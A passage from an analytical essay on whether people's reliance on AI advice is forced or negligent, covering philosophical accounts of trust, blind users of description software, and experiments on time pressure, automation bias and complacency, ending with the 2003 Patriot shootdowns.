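Ryan also has a practical reason for his position. *In AI We Trust* warns that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. At the bank, a report that the analyst "trusted the program too much" would mention her and the program but not the manager who set the length of her queue. The word "trust" may also make checking a program seem disloyal, even though auditing a program doesn't wrong it. By contrast, a parent who lends a teenager the car and secretly follows him home isn't trusting him, and he may resent it.

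Viehoff thinks the case against trusting machines is not decisive. We partly decide what the word "trust" covers, so philosophers should ask what we need the concept for. It should distinguish trust from mere reliance, explain what people do, fit their emotional responses and make sense of distrust. Viehoff argues that the choice of concept would matter little if everyone shared and understood the same one. In practice they don't, and a narrow concept then makes machines harder to *distrust*, a drawback its defenders have overlooked.

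This might matter to the analyst who complains to her manager. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katherine Hawley holds that to distrust someone is to believe that she has a commitment but not rely on her to meet it. A program has no commitments, so on this account the analyst cannot distrust it. She could call it unreliable instead. Her manager would learn more from a figure for how many stolen passwords it misses, but she may not have one. Saying "I don't trust it" lets her object based on a few bad cases, before an audit. This is a fair point in favour of the wider concept, though "I doubt that it's reliable" would work nearly as well.

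In one of the accounts that Viehoff discusses, by Philip Nickel, people trust a system when they are disposed to give it discretion over something they value and expect it to serve its purpose, and if it fails they blame its designers. This allows for trust in machines, but it suggests looking for that trust in the bank's managers rather than the analyst. The managers gave the program its discretion when they bought it and decided how many alerts it would handle, and the analyst works with that decision. They had alternatives and could come to regret their choice, so they meet Luhmann's condition too.

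Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, suspects that no single attitude fits all these accounts, because people take a root notion of trust and stretch it to fit new situations. That is probably true of the word, and would explain why so many of the definitions seem right about some cases and wrong about others. But the analysts would still differ whatever we called their attitudes, because more time would help the one who doubts the program and might make no difference to the one who has stopped thinking about it.

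### People who cannot see what the software describes

Some people have to rely on AI for reasons that have little to do with speed. A11y Paradise's *Enforced Trust*, a glossary entry on accessibility, describes how blind people have to trust technologies and sighted people without being able to verify independently what they are told. A blind man who photographs a letter and listens to an AI system's description of it cannot check the description against the letter. The entry attributes this kind of dependence to an imbalance of knowledge and to wider inequalities of power in the design of assistive technology.

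His reliance may be forced in the same sense as the analyst's, but for a different reason. She could check an alert if she had ten minutes, but he couldn't see the letter however long he had. He can sometimes check a description another way, such as by smelling a carton that the software says is milk. For a letter, he could try a second program, which might make the same mistake, or ask a neighbour, but then he would have to rely on the neighbour instead.

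Suppose the neighbour is the only sighted person nearby, so the blind man has no one else to ask and no way to check what he is told. He can still trust the neighbour in Baier's full sense, by relying on the neighbour's good will. This is strong evidence that people can trust without having an alternative or being able to verify anything. The software has no good will, so on Baier's account the blind man relies on it but does not trust it. "Enforced trust" covers both cases, although they differ in the way Baier thought important.

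On the other accounts, whether reliance counts as trust depends on the user and the occasion. If a blind user reads all his post with the software and never considers an alternative, Luhmann would call his attitude confidence rather than trust. If he considers waiting for the pharmacy to open but decides to risk letting the software read the dose on a medicine bottle, Luhmann would say he trusts it. In Nguyen's sense, he trusts the software whenever he has stopped asking whether it works. For Hieronymi, the user's blindness may give him a compelling reason to act on the software's description but no reason to believe it.

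None of these accounts implies that his blindness makes him trust the software. His blindness may force him to rely on it, so "enforced reliance" would be a more accurate name. A software company that treats reliance as trust could count how often its blind customers act on the product's descriptions and report that they trust it, when some of them think it is poor and have nothing better.

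## What experiments show about time pressure and overload

To test whether time pressure makes people accept more of a machine's mistakes, researchers usually give people a task with advice from a machine, make some of the advice wrong, and see whether people with less time accept more of the wrong advice.

Time pressure could make people rely on AI advice more or less. A hurried person has less time to notice that advice is wrong, but also less time to ask for it or to change her mind after getting it.

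### Whether hurried people accept more errors

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, found a clear increase in over-reliance on AI under time pressure. Online participants prescribed medicines for sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of logical rules, so anyone with enough time could work out the best medicine. An AI system recommended the best medicine for about 60% of the aliens, an acceptable but inferior one for 20%, and a wrong one for 20%. Participants counted as over-relying if they gave the AI's answer when it was inferior or wrong.

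The main experiment had 316 participants, who worked for 20 minutes. Some saw timers, including one that recommended spending no more than 60 seconds on each alien. Among people who saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle, those with timers over-relied 59% of the time, compared with 41% for those without timers. The timers also cut the average time per alien from 76 seconds to 41. Accuracy, which included half credit for the inferior medicine, fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, while the accuracy of people who had no AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51.

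Whether the timers did harm depends on whether one counts points or mistakes. At the average pace without time pressure, a person would treat about 16 aliens in 20 minutes and score about 12 points. At the average pace under time pressure, she would treat about 29 and score about 22, but she would also accept about seven poor recommendations instead of two or three. That tradeoff is good if a mistake only means losing a point, but it might be terrible in a hospital.

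Some of the increase may have had little to do with the AI. The inferior medicine fit the symptoms, so a hurried person working alone might also have settled for it. Swaroop and colleagues would still count that choice as over-reliance if the AI happened to recommend the same medicine.

Experts doing a familiar task gave a different result. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Some genetic tests work only if a sample contains enough tumour, so an overestimate can lead doctors to trust a test result too much. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, a timer counted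 down from ten seconds. The estimates came from a real AI system, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least that much tumour. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the expert moved their estimate across 25% to agree with the AI. The AI was right in 29 of these cases. In the other 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates, the expert gave up a correct judgement to follow wrong advice.

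This happened equally often with and without the timer, in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. But the mistakes made under time pressure were larger, off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it.

Neither comparison is strong evidence, because each relies on so few cases. Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether the difference in size was statistically significant. If the cases were independent, the 8.4-point gap would have a standard error of about 6, so chance could easily explain it. Chance could also have masked a real increase in frequency, such as from 7% to 9%.

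The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. When the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong, the share of judgements overturned must therefore have been higher than 7%. However, an expert might estimate 22% for an image one week and 28% for the same image a fortnight later, even without advice. No group repeated the task unaided, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency.

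The AI helped on the whole. It reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the ten-second timer, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Experts who had the AI and the timer did slightly better than experts who had no AI and no timer.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, also found no increase in the acceptance of wrong advice, although they expected one. They use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. Their participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the experimenters had secretly instructed to give the right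 answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People who consulted it and got a wrong answer followed that answer about 80% of the time.

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the others unlimited time. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 74.6% of the time without a limit and 72.3% with one. They followed its right answers 80.3% of the time without a limit and 67.4% with one, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. People with the time limit also consulted the chatbot slightly less. Together, these rates imply that people took the chatbot's wrong answer on roughly 40% of the puzzles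 where one was available without the limit, and on 36% with it.

Running out of time may have hidden some of the effect. Shaw and Nave scored unanswered puzzles as incorrect. If they also treated those puzzles as cases of not following the chatbot, a participant who meant to copy its answer but was too slow would have been counted as rejecting it.

Under the time limit, people would have done better by copying every answer the chatbot gave, although they had no way of knowing this. They solved only 32.6% of the puzzles when working alone, while the chatbot was right about half the time. Shaw and Nave accept that surrendering to the system can be sensible when it is more accurate than the person.

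### How much weight people give to advice

Counting accepted errors treats advice as something people either take or leave. A pathologist can also move part of the way towards it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, went back to the pathology experiment and measured how far the experts moved, using this formula:

weight = |final estimate − own estimate| / (|final estimate − AI estimate| + |final estimate − own estimate|)

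If the expert's final estimate lies between her first-round estimate and the AI's, the weight is the fraction of that distance she moved. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its figure.

The timer raised the average weight by a small but statistically significant amount, from 0.48 to 0.54 (0.49 to 0.55 in the 2024 report). If an expert first said 20% and the AI said 40%, she would end at 29.6% with a weight of 0.48 and at 30.8% with a weight of 0.54.

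Rosbach and colleagues interpret the movement towards the AI as *anchoring*, which means giving too much influence to a figure someone has seen. It is not clear that a weight of 0.54 is too much, since they cite research suggesting that about a half is rational for independent, well-intentioned advice. The timer also made the experts' unaided estimates less accurate, and people should listen more to others when their own judgement gets worse. It is more worrying that the experts still moved towards the AI, though less, when its estimate was further from the truth than their own.

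In the statistical model, experience had twice the effect of the timer. Experts with over 15 years in the field gave the AI about 0.12 less weight than those with five to ten years. Experts who felt more confident with the AI on the screen gave it more weight. Their confidence may have made them careless, or they may have felt confident because they agreed with the AI.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports a similar effect of time pressure. The 129 participants compared pairs of faces that disappeared after two, five or ten seconds, and gave their own answer before seeing a facial recognition system's decision. They relied more on the system when they had less time. As with the pathologists, this may have been reasonable, since people who see the faces for only two seconds have less evidence of their own to weigh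 against the system's answer.

On longer projects, people can respond to a deadline by handing more of the work to AI. For *Offloading Score* (2026), Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues hired 40 experienced freelance developers to build small web applications with whatever AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The researchers recorded what the developers did and used a language model to estimate how many steps the same work would have taken without AI. The *offloading score* is the share of steps that AI saved, so a project that took 60 steps instead of 100 would score 0.4.

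Developers given one hour had an average score of 0.451, compared with 0.308 for those given four. The one-hour group reused the AI's output with little or no change in 25.6% of their interactions with it, compared with 11.9% for the four-hour group, and rejected it less often (15.6% against 22.8%). Both groups reported almost the same mental load, perhaps because handing work to the AI kept the load down for developers with less time.

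This experiment mainly tested the offloading score. Padmakumar and colleagues assumed from earlier research that time pressure increases reliance, and they took the difference between the groups as a sign that the score works, so the experiment isn't fully independent evidence for that assumption. They did not measure how much of the reused code was faulty. They asked the developers ten questions about the applications they had just built, and those with higher offloading scores tended to know slightly less. The correlation was weak, at −0.145, but strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers left out the roughly 30% of developers who had relied heavily on AI and still understood their code. Some of these developers had used the AI to learn how to build features that were new to them. The researchers picked out this group after seeing the results, so the stronger correlation should be treated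 with some caution.

### Cadets, officers and civilians

Soldiers may respond differently from freelance developers or people recruited online. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants judged from the wings and tails of ten aircraft whether each was friendly or enemy, with either 10 or 7 seconds per aircraft. After most of their answers, they received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

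The main results cover the five easier aircraft, where participants could see enough to check the advice. Civilians switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. These seem to be percentages of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimates were 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets.

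The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 45.1% for civilians and 44.4% for cadets. These rates are far higher than those for following wrong advice, but they are hard to interpret. The paper defines following advice as switching to it, so the figures seem likely to include many people who were right the first time and kept their answer. If so, they greatly overstate people's aversion to the AI. Otherwise, if the percentages cover all the easier trials with AI advice, people must have rejected nine in ten correct recommendations, since only about half of those trials had correct advice.

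Kahn and colleagues do not report separate main results for the 7-second and 10-second limits, and only the practice rounds had no time limit, so their experiment can't show whether less time made anyone accept more errors. It does show how much two groups can differ under the same limits. The cadets were better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against 52% for the civilians. With only two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. But the groups still differed after the adjustment for practice scores, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

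The cadets also paid more attention to what they were told about the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of trials when told it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The civilians switched at about the same rate in both cases. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools.

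A smaller experiment in Brussels did compare two time limits. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 military cadets and officers act as drone operators, with and without AI advice. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. They attacked in 95.8% of the cases where an attack was clearly justified and in 1.8% of those where it clearly was not. They attacked in 60.3% of the remaining cases, where attacking could harm civilians or infrastructure and holding back could endanger allied troops.

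Salatino and colleagues expected hurried participants to rely more on the AI. They report no effect of the time limit on decisions to attack, and don't report how often participants followed the AI's advice. Participants did feel less responsible for their decisions. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 75.2 to 69.1 when they had AI advice, and from 73.3 to 70.8 when they had 4 seconds instead of 15. Salatino and colleagues take the second drop as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to over-reliance, but people can feel slightly less responsible for a decision and still check it just as carefully.

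### Why the results differ

The effect of time pressure seems to depend heavily on whether people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Swaroop and colleagues had another group choose a medicine first, then see the AI's recommendation and decide whether to change their choice. Under time pressure, over-reliance rose from 36% to 44% in this group, compared with 41% to 59% among people who saw the recommendation at the start.

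Once a person has given an answer, keeping it is the quickest option. An experiment by Cao and others, described by Swaroop and colleagues, fits this explanation. Giving people less time to look at a problem before their first answer did not consistently make them rely more on the AI, but giving them less time to reconsider after its advice usually made them rely on it less. The cadets and civilians who identified aircraft had also answered first, which may be one reason they so seldom switched to a wrong answer.

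Shaw and Nave's participants could get help before answering, but opening a chat and asking for it used up some of their 30 seconds. The bank's analyst, by contrast, reads the recommendation first and can accept it with one click. The experiment in which each alien came with a recommendation is probably the closest of these to her job, though the task is otherwise unlike bank work.

Recording participants' answers before they see the advice also lets researchers distinguish people misled by the advice from those who would have made the same mistake alone. But it gives participants a judgement to defend, which many real operators never have time to form, so these experiments may produce less automation bias than ordinary work does.

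The experiments also differ in whether people could check the advice. The aliens' symptoms and rules stayed on the screen, so failing to use them looks like what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias. In the harder rounds of the aircraft task, the image hid one of the three features, so participants sometimes could not tell whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues sensibly left those rounds out when they counted errors of bias. Including them would increase the measured acceptance of wrong advice, but much of it would not be the participants' fault.

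Experiments that put the same person under both conditions may also underestimate the effect of time pressure. In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Among people who saw the recommendation first, over-reliance was 56% with timers and 51% without, a difference that was not significant. People who had worked under a timer kept working quickly after it disappeared, which may have narrowed the difference. The pathologists and drone operators also worked under both conditions and may have carried over habits in the same way. If operators behave like this at work, those who check less during a busy morning may keep checking less in a quiet afternoon.

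Researchers can also describe the same experiment in opposite ways. Rieger and Manzey gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen each luggage X-ray. Rosbach and colleagues cite the experiment as a case of people relying less on automation when time was short. Salatino and colleagues cite it as evidence that time pressure is harmful, noting that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. Both descriptions can be true, since hurried people could agree with the machine less often than unhurried people and still accept many of its mistakes.

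### Timers, queues and penalties

Almost all of these experiments test time pressure rather than overload. A participant with a ten-second timer can use all ten seconds without losing time for the next image, whereas the analyst who spends an extra minute on one alert has a minute less for the others. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' deadlines also come from the number of specimens they have to examine rather than from a countdown on each one. The alien experiment comes closer to a queue, because participants had 20 minutes to treat as many patients as they could, though nothing happened to the aliens they didn't reach.

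The sessions were also short. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and except in the coding projects, nobody worked under pressure for close to a whole shift. Operators might tire and accept more of the system's output as the day goes on. They might also learn where it tends to go wrong and choose their checks better. None of these experiments can show which effect is stronger.

The AIs in these experiments made far more mistakes than most employers would tolerate. The AI in the alien experiment failed to recommend the best medicine 40% of the time, and Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time. Experimenters need frequent errors to have enough cases to measure. If an AI were wrong about 2% of images, two out of three people who looked at 20 images would never see a mistake. People who often see errors have more reason to stay alert, so these experiments may underestimate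 how much people accept from a system that seldom fails. But it would also be more reasonable to accept that system's output.

Nobody in these experiments faced a consequence like losing a job or harming a patient. Shaw and Nave tested rewards in a third experiment, with 450 people and no time limit. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among people who received neither payment nor feedback. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. They still followed most of the wrong answers. Because they received money and feedback together, it is impossible to tell which of the two helped.

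Feedback may matter because people's confidence was a poor indicator of error. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people without it, even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third, participants were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Still, more confident answers were somewhat more likely to be correct.

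Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents these findings as important for anyone who manages people. To repeat the third experiment at work, a manager would first need to know which answers were right. The puzzles came with an answer key, but at the bank someone would have to spend five minutes rechecking each alert before the analyst could learn whether she was right to close it.

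## What experiments show about complacency and overconfidence

An operator who believes she is checking the AI's output properly doesn't feel forced to trust it and has no reason to ask for more time. If she is wrong about how well she is checking, she may be accepting errors she could have caught. The claim that speed and volume leave operators no choice therefore depends partly on whether they know which errors they are missing.

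### How complacency grows

In a second hypothetical case, an analyst at a quieter bank has ten minutes for every alert. She handles 48 a day, or 960 in a 20-day working month. Her program gets 0.5% of them wrong, or about five a month. At first she opens the login records every time. If a proper check reveals 80% of errors, she finds about four a month, and nearly all her other checks confirm the recommendation.

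She also has reports to write, and her manager can see those, so she starts checking only a quarter of the alerts, and later only a tenth. At a quarter, she finds about one error a month. At a tenth, she finds an average of 0.4 a month, and in roughly two months out of three she finds none. The program makes as many mistakes as before, but in those months she hears about one only if it causes trouble.

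She could correct for this by dividing the errors she finds by the number of checks she makes, as an auditor would. If she relies on her memory of recent errors instead, she will think that the program has improved. Each cut in checking then makes the next one seem more sensible, and she can become complacent without deciding to check less carefully.

The first experimental evidence that automation can make people complacent came from a flight simulation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer and manage fuel over four half-hour sessions while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. Participants had to catch any that the system missed. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes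 for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had a constant detection rate were catching substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than those whose system had a changing rate.

The systems that performed consistently included poor ones as well as good ones. If people using a consistently poor system also became less watchful, trust in a good system can't fully explain the effect. Perhaps they had settled into a routine for monitoring the system, which changes in its performance would have disrupted.

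When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the system's reliability made no difference. The lapses therefore depended on having other tasks, which seems to support the view that workload is to blame. But people whose system varied in reliability caught more of its failures while doing the same steering and fuel tasks. Unless their closer monitoring made them fly worse, the workload did not make the misses unavoidable. Even then, before judging the misses, Moray and Inagaki would ask how closely an ideal operator would have watched the system.

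### Errors with nothing else to do

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, came to associate automation bias with juggling several tasks. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed research from human factors and health care and found the bias in single tasks too. Most of these tasks involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and they had high *verification complexity*, meaning that checking the output took a lot of mental work. For example, a doctor who reads a heart trace with a computer's interpretation printed above it may have nothing else to watch, but to check the interpretation she has to interpret the trace herself.

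Lyell and Coiera conclude that automation bias seems to be associated with the mental load of a decision, whether or not the person has other tasks, and that reducing this load might reduce the bias. This extends the argument about workload, because one difficult case could overload an operator who has no other cases waiting. But the evidence is patchy, because the studies they reviewed reported automation bias in very different ways, and few gave the statistical significance of the bias compared with a control condition. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how many of the errors people would have made anyway.

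*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the experiment in which medical students prescribed drugs with the help of software, tested the effect of load more directly. The experimenters varied the complexity of the scenarios and interrupted the students in some of them. They expected complexity and interruptions to increase automation bias, but neither had any effect. If anything, wrong advice had its largest effect in the simpler scenarios.

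Perhaps the complex scenarios were not much harder for students near the end of their degree. Researchers have no agreed way to measure complexity, so it is hard to say how much load an experiment like this puts on people. The other possibility is that students checked less because they had the software, regardless of how easy checking was. Those who spent a smaller share of their time on the drug references did make more errors. If the software was the reason they checked less, many of them could have checked but didn't see the need. They had some reason to think this, since correct alerts from the software greatly reduced prescribing errors.

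### Physicians and a failing system

Complacency does most harm when a system that used to work well stops doing so. A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested whether physicians would notice such a change. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that the researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Six physicians (12.5%) mentioned without being asked that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when asked directly.

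The physicians seem to have trusted the system too little at the start and too much at the end. If they scored 81% while the system was right 90% of the time, they would have done better by copying it, and they must have rejected its correct answer for at least 9% of the sounds. In the last stage, if the system was wrong about every sound, every correct answer they gave contradicted it. Neely is right that they did not reliably override the system, but they did so more than half the time. It is surprising that they disagreed with it so often yet did not report that it had declined.

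Part of the explanation may be that a physician cannot see the system's error rate. Unless someone tells her the right answers, she can only see how often it disagrees with her. Suppose that there are two possible answers, that she would be right 70% of the time on her own, and that her mistakes are independent of the system's. If the system is right with probability *r*, they disagree with probability:

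0.7 × (1 − r) + 0.3 × r

Over 20 sounds, a physician should expect to disagree with the system about seven times if it is 90% reliable, nine times if it is 60% reliable and ten times if it is 50% reliable. The difference between seven and nine could easily be chance, so even an attentive physician might miss the first drop, from 90% to 60%. If the system is always wrong, she should expect 14 disagreements, which are much harder to overlook. But a physician who is unsure of her own ear may blame herself for the extra disagreements.

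The researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in the last stage. Some physicians may have decided that the recordings were at fault rather than the AI. The mismatch may also have made the sounds harder to classify, in which case following bad advice doesn't explain all of the fall in accuracy.

One group had to judge each sound before seeing the AI's answer. This technique, called *cognitive forcing*, is meant to make people think before the AI influences them, but it did not improve their performance. In the last stage they scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

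This result is disappointing because people who chose a medicine for each alien before seeing the AI's recommendation had accepted fewer of its mistakes. But the aliens' symptoms and the rules for treating them stayed on the screen, so participants could work out a good answer and confirm it, whereas a heart sound comes with no such rules. Answering first protects a person only if her first answer is right and she keeps it, and the mismatched cues may have made good first answers rare. With only 48 physicians in the trial, a few people could account for much of the 13-point gap, so the result is weak evidence that judging first does harm. It is still a good reason not to depend on judging first as a remedy.

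The trial tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The paper describes its findings as initial evidence. Another limitation is that the system failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. But this makes the physicians' silence more worrying, since a slow decline would presumably be even harder to notice.

The physicians at least knew they were being studied, and Neely doubts that credit officers or junior lawyers who approve dozens of AI outputs a day would do better. That is plausible for work where nobody learns the right answer. A credit officer eventually learns which borrowers default, but that may take years, and she doesn't learn whether the applicants she turned down would have repaid.

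### Overconfidence in the system

A physician who fails to notice a decline may have started with too high an opinion of the machine. In 2002, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues compared how much people relied on automated and human aids. Nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma each took part in one of three experiments on a visual detection task. Jovchevski and colleagues describe high initial expectations, which can only have come from opinions of machines in general, since participants had not yet seen the aid perform.

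A much larger survey suggests that this reputation has limits. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the aircraft task that Kahn later used with West Point cadets. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice. About 46% agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. But when Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, people changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an AI. The reverse was true only when they described the adviser as still in testing and training.

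This description also mattered more to people whose general trust in AI was above average than to those whose trust was below it. The more trusting group was substantially more likely to change their answers for a well-tested AI than for one still in testing. A bank that publishes its program's test results might therefore have more influence on analysts who already trust AI than on those who doubt it.

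People can be complacent about a system without being overconfident in it. The students in Skitka's simulation underestimated how often their aid was right, and they still followed its mistakes. An operator can have a modest, accurate opinion of a program and still let errors through because she thinks she would notice them.

### Overconfidence in oneself

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because such people would feel that they understood it without seeing its limits. They based this on the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, in which people with shallow knowledge of a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as it deserved.

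In one experiment, researchers scored each participant's background in AI. Familiarity, such as having heard about AI from friends or the news, made up two fifths of the score. Experience, such as having programmed or used certain applications, made up another two fifths, and a short quiz the rest. According to their statistical model, people with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI. The chance rose to 25% as scores increased, then fell to 16% for people with the highest scores.

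As familiarity alone increased, participants' chance of changing their answer rose from 19% to 29%, the largest rise, and then fell to 22%. As quiz scores increased, it rose from 22% to 25% and then fell to 16%. Hearing about AI therefore seems to have made people more willing to follow it than knowing facts about it did. This fits the idea that shallow knowledge makes people overconfident, but the survey did not measure whether participants overestimated their own understanding. Horowitz and Kahn also did not assign people to learn about AI, so the survey could not show that participants' backgrounds caused the difference.

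A change of answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The advice was right or wrong at random, so some people who followed it were correcting an error. The participants who had scored below 60% in the practice rounds provide better evidence. Among those whose changes affected whether their answers were correct, the share who went from wrong to right rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. People who knew more about AI seem to have been better at telling which advice to take, not just more reluctant to take it.

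The upper end of the curve depends on relatively few people. Scores ran from 0 to nearly 0.9, but three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. Reliance peaked near the average score. If the pattern holds among operators, a short introduction to AI could make the wariest of them rely on it more. More thorough teaching may do better. Kahn and colleagues think the West Point cadets' lower rate of automation bias suggests that training can help.

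Confidence in one's skill at the task itself had a different effect. Horowitz and Kahn told people whether each practice answer was right, so by the end of practice they had a fair idea of how good they were. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. This is roughly sensible, since people who are good at a task have less to gain from advice.

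Too little self-confidence can also hide a machine's failures. A 2022 study by Chong and others, cited by Horowitz and Kahn, found that people often blame themselves for the AI's mistakes and "enter a vicious cycle of relying on a poorly performing AI". This could explain why physicians who so often disagreed with a failing system did not report that it had got worse. Pilots who are confident in their ability to monitor a cockpit may be less prone to complacency, but they may also use automation less when they are busy.

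Confidence becomes dangerous when it no longer depends on the operator's own work. Shaw and Nave's participants were more confident in their answers when they had a chatbot, even though it was wrong about half the time. A pilot who has practised monitoring and seen the results may have good reason to be confident in it. An analyst who closes alerts after a glance and never learns which were intrusions has no such reason to think she would spot a bad recommendation.

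### Operators who could have checked

Some operators, then, did have a choice about relying on the AI. The analyst at the quieter bank had an acceptable way to check the program, with ten minutes and the login records available, and only her impression of the program kept her from opening them. Some of the people in the flight simulation could probably have watched more closely too, as others with the same workload did.

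She isn't necessarily to blame for this. She needed both time to check and a reason to think checking was worthwhile, and her employer controlled much of the information that could have given her that reason. If nobody rechecks closed alerts, she has no easy way to learn that the program makes five mistakes a month. Jovchevski and colleagues would call her negligent only if she ought to have known better. That charge is fair if the bank had told her the error rate and what a missed intrusion costs, but much less fair if it had called the program excellent and praised her reports.

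The physicians are harder to judge. They had the heart sounds as well as the AI's answers, but some may not have been able to tell from the sounds that an answer was wrong. A person who lacks the skill to recognise an error is as unable to check the answer as a person who lacks the time, so her reliance may be forced even when she is under no time pressure.

An employer could find out why its staff miss errors by changing one thing at a time. More time should help an operator who knows she is skipping checks. It would do little for a complacent analyst, who already has enough time, but a list of the errors she missed last month might prompt her to start checking the records again. An operator who has both the time and the list and still misses errors probably lacks the skill to recognise them or the information that would reveal them.

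An operator can be both overloaded and overconfident. The analyst with one minute per alert may believe that her glance catches every bad recommendation. This belief makes little difference to how many errors get through, because she couldn't have checked most of the alerts anyway, but it will lead her to tell her manager that the work is manageable. If she knew that she was missing about sixteen errors a shift, she could say so and ask for a shorter queue.

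## Whether operators in real cases could have refused

Investigators of a real disaster have to work out how long the operator had and which outputs were wrong, often from witnesses with reputations to protect, whereas an experimenter already knows both. Three questions help to compare the cases: how long the operator had, whether she could check the output, and what consequences she would have faced for refusing it. Her reliance was forced if she had no time or no means to check, or if refusing would have had consequences that no one could reasonably ask her to bear. If she could have checked the output and refused it with little consequence to herself, neglect is the better explanation.

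### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires at the ones it classifies as threats. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

How an operator can refuse depends on the system's mode. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless someone stops it, so the operator has to spot the mistake and intervene before the launch. In semi-automatic mode, it picks out the threats but a person has to order the shot, so the operator can refuse by doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army's guidance made automatic mode the default. But in some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an attack on a misidentified aircraft.

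The Patriot operators could have refused by doing nothing, but they had only about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. Patriot had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the crew believed it was coming for them. They checked for the electronic signal that friendly aircraft send and received none. They also could not consult their headquarters' wider picture of the airspace, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. According to the inquiry, Patriot would probably have reclassified the plane as it turned if the crew had waited, but they had no way of knowing that.

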